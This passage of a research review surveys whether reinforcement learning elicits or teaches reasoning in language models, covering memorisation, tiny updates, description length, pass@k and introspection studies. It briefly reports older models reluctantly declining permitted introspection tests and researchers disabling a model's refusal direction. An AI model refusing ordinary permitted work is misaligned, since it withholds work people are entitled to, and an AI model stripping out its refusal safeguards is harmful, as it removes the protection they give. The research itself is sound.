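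A more serious objection is that Qwen models may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and correctly answered 53.6% of the problems without seeing the full question. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed no problems exactly.

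If a model has memorised the solutions, a tiny update might only make it more likely to recite them. The update would still bring out something that was in the weights, but it would be poor evidence about reasoning. Memorisation could also explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves on MATH-500 even when it is trained with random rewards, an earlier finding that Wu and colleagues reproduced. They argue that the training algorithm favours tokens that are already very probable, and that for a memorised problem these tokens tend to lead to the right answer.

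To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement on these problems. With them, the Qwen model did better than the best of its 16 attempts before this training, so reinforcement learning can do more than bring back memorised answers. (The next section examines comparisons over many more attempts.) However, these experiments did not use tiny updates.

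The benchmarks in the TinyLoRA experiments offer a partial check. Wu and colleagues found strong signs of memorisation for MATH-500 but almost none for another set, Minerva Math. GSM8K was not among the six benchmarks they audited. The table combines their results for the base model Qwen2.5-7B with the scores that Morris and colleagues report for its post-trained version:

| Benchmark | Problems completed exactly from the first 60% | Untrained score | 13 trained numbers | 196 trained numbers | Full fine-tuning |
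|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 21.2% | 64.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 25.7% | 27.1% | 37.1% | 38.6% |

With 13 trained numbers, the model achieved 74% of the full gain on MATH-500 but only 11% on Minerva Math. With 196 numbers, which take up less than 400 bytes, it achieved 88% of the full gain on both. Memorisation may therefore explain part of the gain from the smallest updates, but it doesn't easily explain the gain from 196 numbers. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and subject matter.

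### Results with other models

The smallest updates are much less effective outside the Qwen family. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved when fewer than five were trained.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested TinyLoRA on ten models. Reinforcement learning with four trained parameters raised the base model Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 6.9 points, while ordinary LoRA, with 81 million trained parameters, raised it by 28.5 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B, reinforcement learning with four or fewer parameters never added more than 1.9 points. The post-trained Qwen model had little left to gain, and even LoRA added only 2.9 points. Full fine-tuning had added 13.6 points to the same model's MATH-500 score in the experiments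 by Morris and colleagues, which is another sign that the size of these gains depends heavily on how the model is tested before the additional training.

With so few numbers to set, researchers can search for good values directly. Kulkarni and colleagues counted how many problems a model solved with each setting they tried, and used a statistical model to choose the next one. Searching over one number raised the Qwen base model's MATH-500 score by 5.8 points, and searching over four raised it by 10.3. Averaged over four model families, the search needed about 2,000 sampled answers to match the final accuracy of reinforcement learning, which typically used 101,000. So for models that respond to tiny updates at all, very little feedback may be enough to find a good update.

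The model families may differ because Qwen's pretraining included more worked mathematics, which gave it more ability to bring out. The differences could also come from leaked problems, or from TinyLoRA's restriction to a few random directions in the weights, which may suit some networks better than others. A tiny update's failure is therefore only weak evidence that the ability is missing, and updates with more trained parameters did improve the Llama models.

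### Excess description length

The number of trained parameters is a crude measure of what a model has learned, because a large update may contain very little new information. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this information in bits. They hope it can distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one.

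The measure treats prediction as a form of compression. If a model gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to transmit that label. This comes to 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 1/8. Now imagine a sender and a receiver with identical copies of a model. Both have the questions, but only the sender has the correct labels. The sender transmits the first label, using the model's own probabilities as the code, and both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. They continue like this through all n examples. The excess description length (EDL) is

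EDL = (total bits sent) − n × (average bits per new example after training)

The second term is the number of bits needed to transmit n fresh examples with the fully trained model. The difference is the part of the message from which the model learned something it can use on new examples.

Suppose two models learn to answer the same kind of yes-or-no question from 1,000 examples, and both start by guessing. The first works out what to do from a single example. Its loss is 1 bit on the first label and 0 on the rest, so its EDL is 1 bit. The second improves steadily, with its loss per label falling from 1 bit to 0 over the 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 500 bits. Accuracy rises from 50% to 100% in both models, so comparing scores before and after training doesn't reveal the difference.

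Donoway and colleagues show that the expected EDL is zero when the labels are random coin flips. Sending 1,000 such labels takes about 1,000 bits, and each new label still takes 1 bit after training. The model may memorise the training labels, but this doesn't help it predict new ones, so it adds nothing to the EDL.

The paper also argues that a single yes-or-no label can remove many bits of uncertainty about which rule a task follows, but this is true only if the label is surprising. Suppose a model starts with 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain question. A "yes" then removes ten bits of uncertainty, but it also takes ten bits to send and has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring. On average, a yes-or-no label can't provide more than one bit, contrary to what the paper suggests. Elicitation can still be very quick, because a model that already has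 the relevant skills may have only a few plausible rules left.

Teaching a new ability usually takes longer than eliciting an existing one because a new ability may have many parts. If a task depends on 100 facts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 520 examples on average to cover them all. Until then, each new example can make the earlier ones more useful. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect the EDL per example to rise at first when training teaches a new ability, and to fall steadily when it elicits an existing one.

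The proven results are more limited. The average EDL is never negative, provided that each training step does not, on average, make the model worse on new data. The average EDL divided by the number of examples equals the gap between the model's average loss during the first pass through the data and its final loss. With enough data, the average EDL also approaches an older measure that compares the model with the best one training could have found. None of these results shows that a low EDL means the ability was already there. A model might instead learn a new rule from a few examples because the rule is simple.

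Donoway and colleagues report an experiment in which first teaching a model multiplication in one notation reduced the information it needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100, and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled what the model knew beforehand. *Bits That Count* (2026) applied EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks, and found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out much of what a model could do.

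EDL has some of the same weaknesses as a count of parameters. It includes whatever the model learns about format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only the answer's tokens. The result also depends on the training method and its settings, such as the learning rate, so models should be compared only when these are the same. So far the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, not the reinforcement learning runs in which 13 trained parameters had their largest effect.

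## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability or make existing ability more reliable?

The gains from tiny updates suggest that reinforcement learning often needs to add very little to a model. They don't show whether a trained model can solve problems that the base model would have failed even with hundreds of attempts. Researchers have tested this by comparing pass@k before and after training, and reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from the problems they chose, especially whether the base model ever solved any of the training problems.

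### Base models catch up over many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing ability more reliable. Its mathematics experiments compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights to versions of them trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The models were rewarded only for correct final answers. The base and trained models got the same prompts, without worked examples, on six benchmarks ranging from the word problems of GSM8K to AIME, a difficult American school competition.

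The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. But the base models gained more from extra attempts, and overtook the trained models on every benchmark after tens or hundreds of them. On Minerva, the base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The team found the same pattern in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests, and in mathematics problems with pictures, though the starting models in those two areas had already had some post-training.

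It may seem odd that a model can improve so much at one attempt and still lose at many. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 1% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on seven of them, but it never solves the other three again. The expected scores are then:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 70% |
| 100 | 63% | 70% |
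| 256 | 92% | 70% |

The base model begins to outperform the trained model at 120 attempts, but the trained model is still far more likely to answer correctly on the first try.

It is an extreme assumption that the trained model never solves the other three problems. If it still solved each of them 0.1% of the time, its pass@256 would be 77%, and with 10,000 attempts both models would almost certainly solve all ten. A crossover therefore shows that some successes have become rarer, but not that training erased the abilities they depend on.

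The reweighting formula doesn't predict even this weaker effect. Under the formula, training with a reward for correct answers can only raise the chance of success on each problem, so pass@k should never fall. Yet in Yue and colleagues' own training run, the model's single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell. Real algorithms learn from a few samples, in this case eight answers per problem, and adjust one set of weights for all problems. Training can therefore favor an approach that works on most problems and make a rarer one that a few problems need less likely. Sampling 32 answers per problem helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher when given enough attempts.

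Trained models also give less varied answers, which is a disadvantage when only one of many attempts has to succeed. To allow for this, the team raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's, so reduced variety explains only part of the gap.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result either. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model could solve, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after the team set aside one unclear case for the base model. The samples are small, but they are good evidence that base models can reason their way to answers they rarely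 give.

The team also argued that the trained models' lines of reasoning already existed in the base models. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, and found that the base model predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as its own more typical ones. But this test covered only two problems, and it could easily miss the step that made a solution new, because perplexity is an average over all tokens. If the base model gives a one-in-a-million chance to one decisive step in a 1,000-token solution, that step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

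Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model at every k. This agrees with the experiments by Venhoff and colleagues, in which imitation seemed to add or alter reasoning steps. But DeepSeek-R1 had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, so some of what the smaller model learned may have come from that training.

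### Longer and broader training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that it did. On some tasks, their starting model failed in every attempt, while the trained model succeeded every time.

NVIDIA's technical report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how the company trained this model, which has 1.5 billion weights. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours and used some 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The team kept a small KL penalty to stop the model's answers from becoming too uniform, but over a long run the penalty would have held the model close to where it started. When progress stalled, they made the current model the new reference point, so that the penalty applied only to further changes.

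The average single-attempt score rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The gain on puzzles may be larger because earlier training had covered them much less, which left more to learn. Some of that gain may also come from format, since the prompts asked for answers between particular tags.

NVIDIA also started from a distilled model, which had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison is not with a true base model. *ProRL* is evidence that long training can take such a model beyond what it could do before, but it can't show whether reinforcement learning alone would have given the base model the same abilities.

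### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Nobody knows exactly what ordinary mathematics a model saw in pretraining, so Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented a task whose parts they could teach separately. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another sorts letters alphabetically. Applied in that order, they turn "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then into "aehist".

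The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct each function on its own. They had the model work through examples with the definitions provided, then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed. In the second stage, the prompts gave only function names, and the model got a reward when its final string was right. The test required the model to combine different functions from those it had combined in the second stage, although it had learned all of them individually in the first.

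After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model scored about 90% on them but had learned almost nothing about combining them. Its scores stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on chains of three or more. After training on pairs, it scored 64% on new pairs. Its scores also rose from 5% to around 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although it had never trained on chains that long.

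Rejection fine-tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the same pairs, reached only 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three. Before reinforcement learning on pairs, more than half of the model's errors on chains of three came from ignoring that the functions were chained. Afterwards these errors disappeared, and most of the remaining ones were mistakes in carrying out a single function.

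The pass@k curves depended on difficulty. On single functions and pairs, the starting model caught up as k grew, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. On longer chains the gap widened, growing from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024 for chains of five functions. Yuan and colleagues argue that a benchmark of mixed difficulty can hide such a gain. For example, if 90 of 100 problems are easy and 10 are hard, a 25-point gain on the hard ones adds only 2.5 points to the total, and a 3-point loss on the easy ones would cancel it.

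The string training also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of the three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on the string task alone, it solved 35%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely. So the ability to combine steps carried over, but only to steps the model already knew.

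Several later experiments also suggest that it matters whether training includes combined tasks. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills gave strong results on each skill but little improvement on problems that needed two of them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in training, which would match their own result with single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practising those skills separately may not be enough for a model to combine them.

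*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to more ordinary mathematics by joining problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. Training on joined pairs instead of the original problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% in a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion. These are average success rates, and they started high, so they are clearer evidence of greater reliability on longer chains than of a new ability.

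Even within one task, the gains are uneven. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree, with numbers at the tips and an operation at each branching point. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than it had trained on, as well as new tree shapes. It mastered shallow, balanced trees such as (a + b) × (c + d) first, and continued to have trouble with right-heavy trees such as a − (b − (c − d)). One possible reason is that a model writes from left to right, so it has to write a before it has worked out the rest.

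### Problems just beyond the model's reach

Yue and colleagues tested mostly mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while Yuan and colleagues used a task that no model had seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reproduced both results in one set-up by controlling what their models had learned. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then ran reinforcement learning on problems from different ranges of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

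Reinforcement learning improved single-attempt scores but never pass@128 on problems of the length seen in pretraining. On longer problems, it could raise pass@128 by up to 42 points. The best training problems for this took 11 to 14 operations, a range that Zhang and colleagues call the model's "edge of competence" and that the pretrained model could solve occasionally. Training on them also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the pretrained model almost always failed. Easier problems leave little to learn, and the model hardly ever earns a reward on much harder ones.

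Partial knowledge also mattered when the team changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. In pretraining, the models saw only the simplest problems in the new setting, with two operations each. When these made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models did not transfer longer reasoning to the new setting after reinforcement learning. With 1%, they did, even on problems with 20 operations. Two base models may therefore do equally badly at a task but respond very differently to the same training.

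### Shortcuts in a rewrite grammar

Llama had seen a great deal of code, including nested functions, so reinforcement learning in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues might only have brought out behavior learned in pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues removed this doubt by training their string-rewriting model from scratch. Their grammar has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one to three longer strings. No two rules share the same longer string, so each longer string contracts to only one letter. They pretrained the model on random chains of expansions and contractions, always applying one rule at a time.

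Suppose the rules expand "a" to "qs", "q" to "nd" and "s" to "iq". Applied one at a time, they can turn "a" into "qs", then "nds", then "ndiq". In the second stage of training, the model has to get from "ndiq" back to "a". If it reverses one expansion at a time, it writes "qiq", then "qs", then "a". The combined steps described earlier, which the researchers call macros, merge successive contractions. For example, a macro goes from "qiq" straight to "a". The model can also save a step by contracting two separate parts at once, going from "ndiq" straight to "qs". The researchers call this a parallel contraction.

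The 256-token limit makes such shortcuts necessary. A solution that uses one rule at a time just fits at level 1, the easiest of the five levels, but is too long at every harder level. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 62.5% of the problems at level 1, 18.8% at level 2 and 6.3% at level 3. It failed all of its more than 32,000 attempts at levels 4 and 5, so we can be 95% confident that its average success rate there was below about one in 11,000.

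During reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3, where it sometimes earned a reward, the model first became better at ordinary contractions. After about 5,000 rounds it began using macros more often, and it discovered new macros fastest at around 10,000 rounds. By the end, most of the macros in its solutions were ones it had used before, so it had a stock of reusable moves that it could apply at levels 4 and 5.

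Not every shortcut was valid, because the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. Abdulsalam and colleagues give a simple expression for how GRPO treats any feature of an answer, such as a particular shortcut. Suppose n of the G attempts at a problem succeed, and the feature appears in k⁺ of the successful attempts and k⁻ of the failed ones. Leaving aside some details of the algorithm, training makes the feature more common if

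k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive, and less common if it is negative. Say two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and both failures. The result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so reinforcement learning discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning ignores the failures, and in the experiment it produced many more invalid shortcuts.

Besides knowing the individual rules, the model apparently needed practice with runs of contractions before reinforcement learning could compress them. When the researchers made contractions rarer in pretraining, the model never reliably developed shortcuts. They then raised the overall share of contractions again but scattered them so that fewer came directly after one another, and this hardly helped.

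The shortcuts are new behaviour, but the claim that the harder problems were out of the pretrained model's reach holds only for the 256-token limit. With more tokens, the model might have solved some of them one step at a time.

The test with Qwen3-4B has the same design. The model had to simplify logic circuits, in which gates such as AND and XOR combine true and false values. The researchers replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each gate does and how to eliminate one gate at a time. For example, B XOR B simplifies to false, and A XOR false simplifies to A. A macro combines these two steps and goes from A XOR (B XOR B) straight to A.

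After the supervised stage, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose plain solution fit within the limit, now 128 tokens. It rarely solved larger circuits, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four harder levels, with only 16 attempts per circuit. All of these solutions used at least one valid macro.

What Qwen learned in training seems to transfer, but only narrowly. It applied the two macros that training required to all 42 test circuits where they fitted, with new variable names each time, so it had not just memorised strings. It also applied a third, similar macro correctly in 7 of 9 cases, although training had never required it. But it did not use the absorption law, which simplifies (X AND Y) OR X to X, in any of the 11 circuits where this would have worked. The law is standard in logic textbooks, so if reinforcement learning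 had simply brought back what Qwen knew about logic from pretraining, we might expect Qwen to have used it at least once.

### When the model doesn't learn to combine steps

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, came to a less favourable conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers start again at 0 after 10, and gave the numbers made-up names. In some problems the model had to find the result of a list of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to work through the operations forwards, backwards, or in a random mixture of the two. They then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems, with six to nine operations.

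The model that had learned both methods went from 47% to 96% on the longer problems. Most of this gain came from learning which method suits which type of problem, and it happened within about 40 training steps. The two models that had learned only one method did not learn the other. The one that had learned to work backwards improved from 39% to 96% on the problems that suit this method, but stayed at about 12% on the others. The one that had learned to work forwards hardly improved, because it was already close to perfect on the problems that suit its method.

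In another experiment, the researchers joined several problems into one, so that the model needed the answer to each part to solve the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on problems with three to five parts if supervised fine-tuning had included two-part examples. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, although the model could solve the parts separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without being shown how.

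This could be because Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with two-part problems, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with problems of at least three parts. Suppose a model that has never seen joined problems links one part to the next correctly 2% of the time. It then solves a two-part problem in 2% of attempts, so about 15% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. A four-part problem has three links, so the success rate is 0.02³, or 8 in a million, and only about one group in 16,000 contains a success.

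Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. If all attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the problem has no effect on the update apart from any KL penalty.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports another negative result, for writing short programs that transform coloured grids. After supervised fine-tuning on one-step programs, reinforcement learning produced no working two-step programs. After supervised fine-tuning that included 250 two-step examples, the model solved 33.6% of problems when given 64 attempts at each. The examples helped only if no single step could do the same job. Mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally, for instance, is the same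 as rotating it by 180 degrees, so the model doesn't need to combine two steps to do it.

Even with good examples, reinforcement learning added only 2.1 points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more, and it didn't lead to longer programs. So some initial success is not always enough for reinforcement learning to add ability. These results were closer to those on Yue and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks than to those on the chains of string functions.

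### Component skills and complete solutions

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what reinforcement learning can do depends on two properties of the model before training. The first is how often it produces a complete correct solution, which a tester can estimate by measuring pass@k with the largest practical k. The second is how well it performs each component skill when told which step to take. Qu scores this by the weakest component, because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

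Qu describes an *amplification* regime, in which a model has all the component skills and sometimes produces complete solutions. Reinforcement learning then makes successes more frequent, with large gains when the model gets one attempt but only small gains when it gets many. Qu places the results of Yue and colleagues in this regime.

A model that has the component skills but almost never combines them is *composition-limited*. One sign is that it can finish a solution when given the first few steps. Reinforcement learning can help such a model considerably, but only if the model happens to produce some complete solutions during training. Otherwise it needs easier combined problems, worked examples or rewards for intermediate steps.

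In the *acquisition-limited* regime, the model also lacks at least one component skill. It usually needs further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or distillation before reinforcement learning can help. The boundaries between the regimes are gradual and shift with the number of attempts that training allows.

To test this, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. F turns 12345 into 23451, and G then turns that into 53451. The models had to carry out sequences of two to four operations that included both. Qu varied the supervised training, then gave every version the same reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B, the results on 150 new problems were as follows:

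| Supervised training | Accuracy on F alone / G alone | pass@1 before → after | pass@64 before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100% / 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 97% / 0% | 0.3% → 17% | 3% → 38% |
| F and G | 100% / 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 100% / 100% | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 100% / 100% | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

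The version trained on F and G performed both operations perfectly but learned nothing from reinforcement learning because it had no complete solutions to build on. This result matches the pattern in *Select and Improve* and supports the explanation that the model there never produced a successful solution to reinforce. A hundred combined examples were enough to change the outcome. In the last row, where the model already solved most problems, reinforcement learning mainly improved its success rate on a single attempt.

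The same training on F and G had a different result in Gemma-3-1B. Before reinforcement learning, this model also failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems. Afterwards it solved 48% of them on the first attempt. Qu found the reason in the training logs: the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That could be as little as one success in 21,000 attempts, which the test would probably have missed. A test score of zero therefore doesn't rule out occasional successes that reinforcement learning can reinforce.

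Tests of component skills can also mislead. The version trained on G only inside combined examples scored 0% on G alone, but it used G correctly in some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that measuring component skills improves predictions made from the rate of complete solutions alone. The models were small, the operations were trivial, and real mathematical problems rarely divide into parts so neatly.

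This account also fits the results on the rewrite grammar, where shortcuts learned on easier problems still worked at the hardest levels. Reinforcement learning needs successes during training, but the training problems can be easier than those in the final test.

If a model has no successes to reinforce, a teacher model can supply some. Cai and colleagues did this for ordinary mathematics with five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find what the current model could solve. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond that limit, and continued with reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 on three benchmarks by 9.8 points over the starting models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points, which is close to what Yue and colleagues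 would have predicted.

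## Can the same training both develop and hide an ability?

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable overall while making some of its rarer successes even rarer. Post-training as a whole can give a model an ability that the base model doesn't show, but also stop the model from showing most of that ability. Researchers have found signs of this in models' ability to notice that someone has inserted a concept into their activations.

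### The test and its control trials

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models. To find a pattern that represents a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then multiplied the resulting vector (a list of numbers) by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at one layer while the model processed a different prompt.

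In that prompt, the researcher tells the model that it will receive injected "thoughts" in half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. "Introspective awareness" in the title refers only to accurate reports of this kind, which depend on the model's internal state.

In control trials, the researcher asks the same question without inserting anything. These trials are essential because a model that always answered yes would appear to detect every insertion. The evidence of detection is the difference between the detection rate (how often the model says yes after an insertion) and the false positive rate (how often it says yes without one). If both rates are 40%, the trials give no evidence that the model can detect insertions.

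At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before correctly naming the concept. Otherwise it could have mentioned the concept first and inferred the injection from its own answer. The released models gave no false positives in 100 control trials, which puts the true rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer was no. This did not produce more yeses, so the injections weren't simply pushing the model towards yes.

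Some older released models were reluctant to take part in such exercises. Their helpful-only variants, which share the same base models, did better. The variants of Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku all had detection rates well above their false positive rates. Some other helpful-only variants often claimed to detect thoughts in control trials too, so training a model not to refuse doesn't reliably bring out the ability. The base models Lindsey tested also gave many false positives, and none did better than chance.

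### Which stage of training makes the difference

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same ability in open-weight models. Most of the experiments used Google's Gemma3-27B and 500 concepts. The base model answered yes in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of insertion trials, so its answers didn't distinguish the two. The released version detected 38% of insertions at its best setting, with no false positives. It detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 of them.

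Even the absence of false positives depends on the prompt. Each prompt begins with a trial number, and the team used 1 to 10. When the prompt began with "Trial 30" instead, the model reliably claimed to detect a thought about apples.

To find out which stage of post-training was responsible, the team tested the published versions of Olmo 3.1 32B. The base and SFT versions gave many false positives and could not distinguish the two kinds of trial. The DPO version was the first with almost no false positives and a moderate detection rate. The team then trained the SFT version further on 5,000 pairs of answers from Olmo's own preference data, changing one part of the method at a time:

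| Model | Detection rate minus false positive rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Published SFT version | −11.5 |
| Published DPO version | +9.8 |
| SFT version, then standard DPO | +14.4 |
| SFT version, then DPO with the preferred answers picked at random | +0.6 |
| SFT version, then DPO with every preference reversed | −21.8 |
| SFT version, then more SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Base model, then standard DPO without SFT | +8.4 |

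Training the model to favour better answers over worse ones helped, but training it only to imitate the better answers did not. A different method that also compared the two answers in each pair worked about as well as DPO (+14.3). The subject of the pairs mattered less. Training only on multilingual pairs gave +14.9 and only on code +8.3, so the models can hardly have learned the task from examples of it.

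A change from negative to positive can also occur without any new ability. Suppose an insertion replaces one in five of the model's answers with a coin flip between yes and no. A model that says yes in 80% of control trials would then say yes in 74% of insertion trials, a difference of −6 points. A model that never says yes in control trials would say yes in 10% of insertion trials, a difference of +10 points. Training that only changed the model's usual answer from yes to no would therefore seem to have created an ability.

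Lindsey's unrelated questions count against this explanation for Opus 4.1, because scrambling should have made the model answer yes to some of them too. The explanation is harder to dismiss for Olmo, because the differences are small and the published DPO version both detected and named the concept in only 3.5% of insertion trials.

### What the released model doesn't show

Macar and colleagues suspected that refusal training was holding Gemma back by teaching it to deny having thoughts. They disabled its refusal direction, the pattern of activity on which refusals largely depend. They made this comparison with weaker insertions, because the modified model became incoherent when the insertions were strong:

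| Version of Gemma3-27B | Says yes after an insertion | Says yes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Released model | 10.8% | 0% |
| Released model with refusal direction disabled | 63.8% | 7.3% |

A tester with only the base model would conclude that the ability never develops, while one with only the released model would find it but measure a detection rate about a sixth of the modified model's. Part of this gap is due to the weak insertions, since the released model detects 38% of stronger ones. The modified model also named the right concept in 24.1% of trials, compared with 4.6% for the released model.

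Disabling the refusal direction also helped in four other models, but by different amounts. With insertions of the same strength, the average gain was 33 percentage points in Gemma and close to zero in Olmo. Disabling a random direction instead mostly made no difference or made the models worse.

The team also tested the idea about denial more directly. They gave released models a short round of preference training on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed an internal state and the other denied it. This raised detection rates in most of the five models, while false positives stayed near zero. Training on pairs that taught only a more emotional style led to many more false positives. The result concerns what models report about themselves and doesn't show whether the affirmations were true.

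A prompt can have a similar effect without any change to the model. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped inserting them and asked the model about the insertion. With a plain prompt, the probability that it answered yes was 0.3% after an insertion and 0.2% without one. When the team added a text that explained how a model could access its earlier internal states and summarised Lindsey's findings, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%.

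The added text contains no clue about whether a particular trial includes an insertion, so it seems to be a "reasonable" prompt in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, one that brings out an ability without supplying it. The team also used the logit lens, which converts the activity of intermediate layers into next-word probabilities. After an insertion, "yes" became very likely a few layers before the end, and the last two or three layers then greatly reduced its probability.

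No single prompt works for every model. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same text reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected by chance. A tester who used only the best prompt for Qwen would have missed the ability in Llama.

### Evidence carriers and gates

To see how Gemma detects insertions, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, tools that break down part of a layer's calculation into many simpler features, each of which responds to a particular kind of content. They found two groups of features that together explain much of the model's behaviour.

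The first group, called *evidence carriers*, becomes more active as an insertion gets stronger. These features are most common in the layers just after the insertion. Some respond to a particular subject, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others respond to things like interjections. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and each contributes very little.

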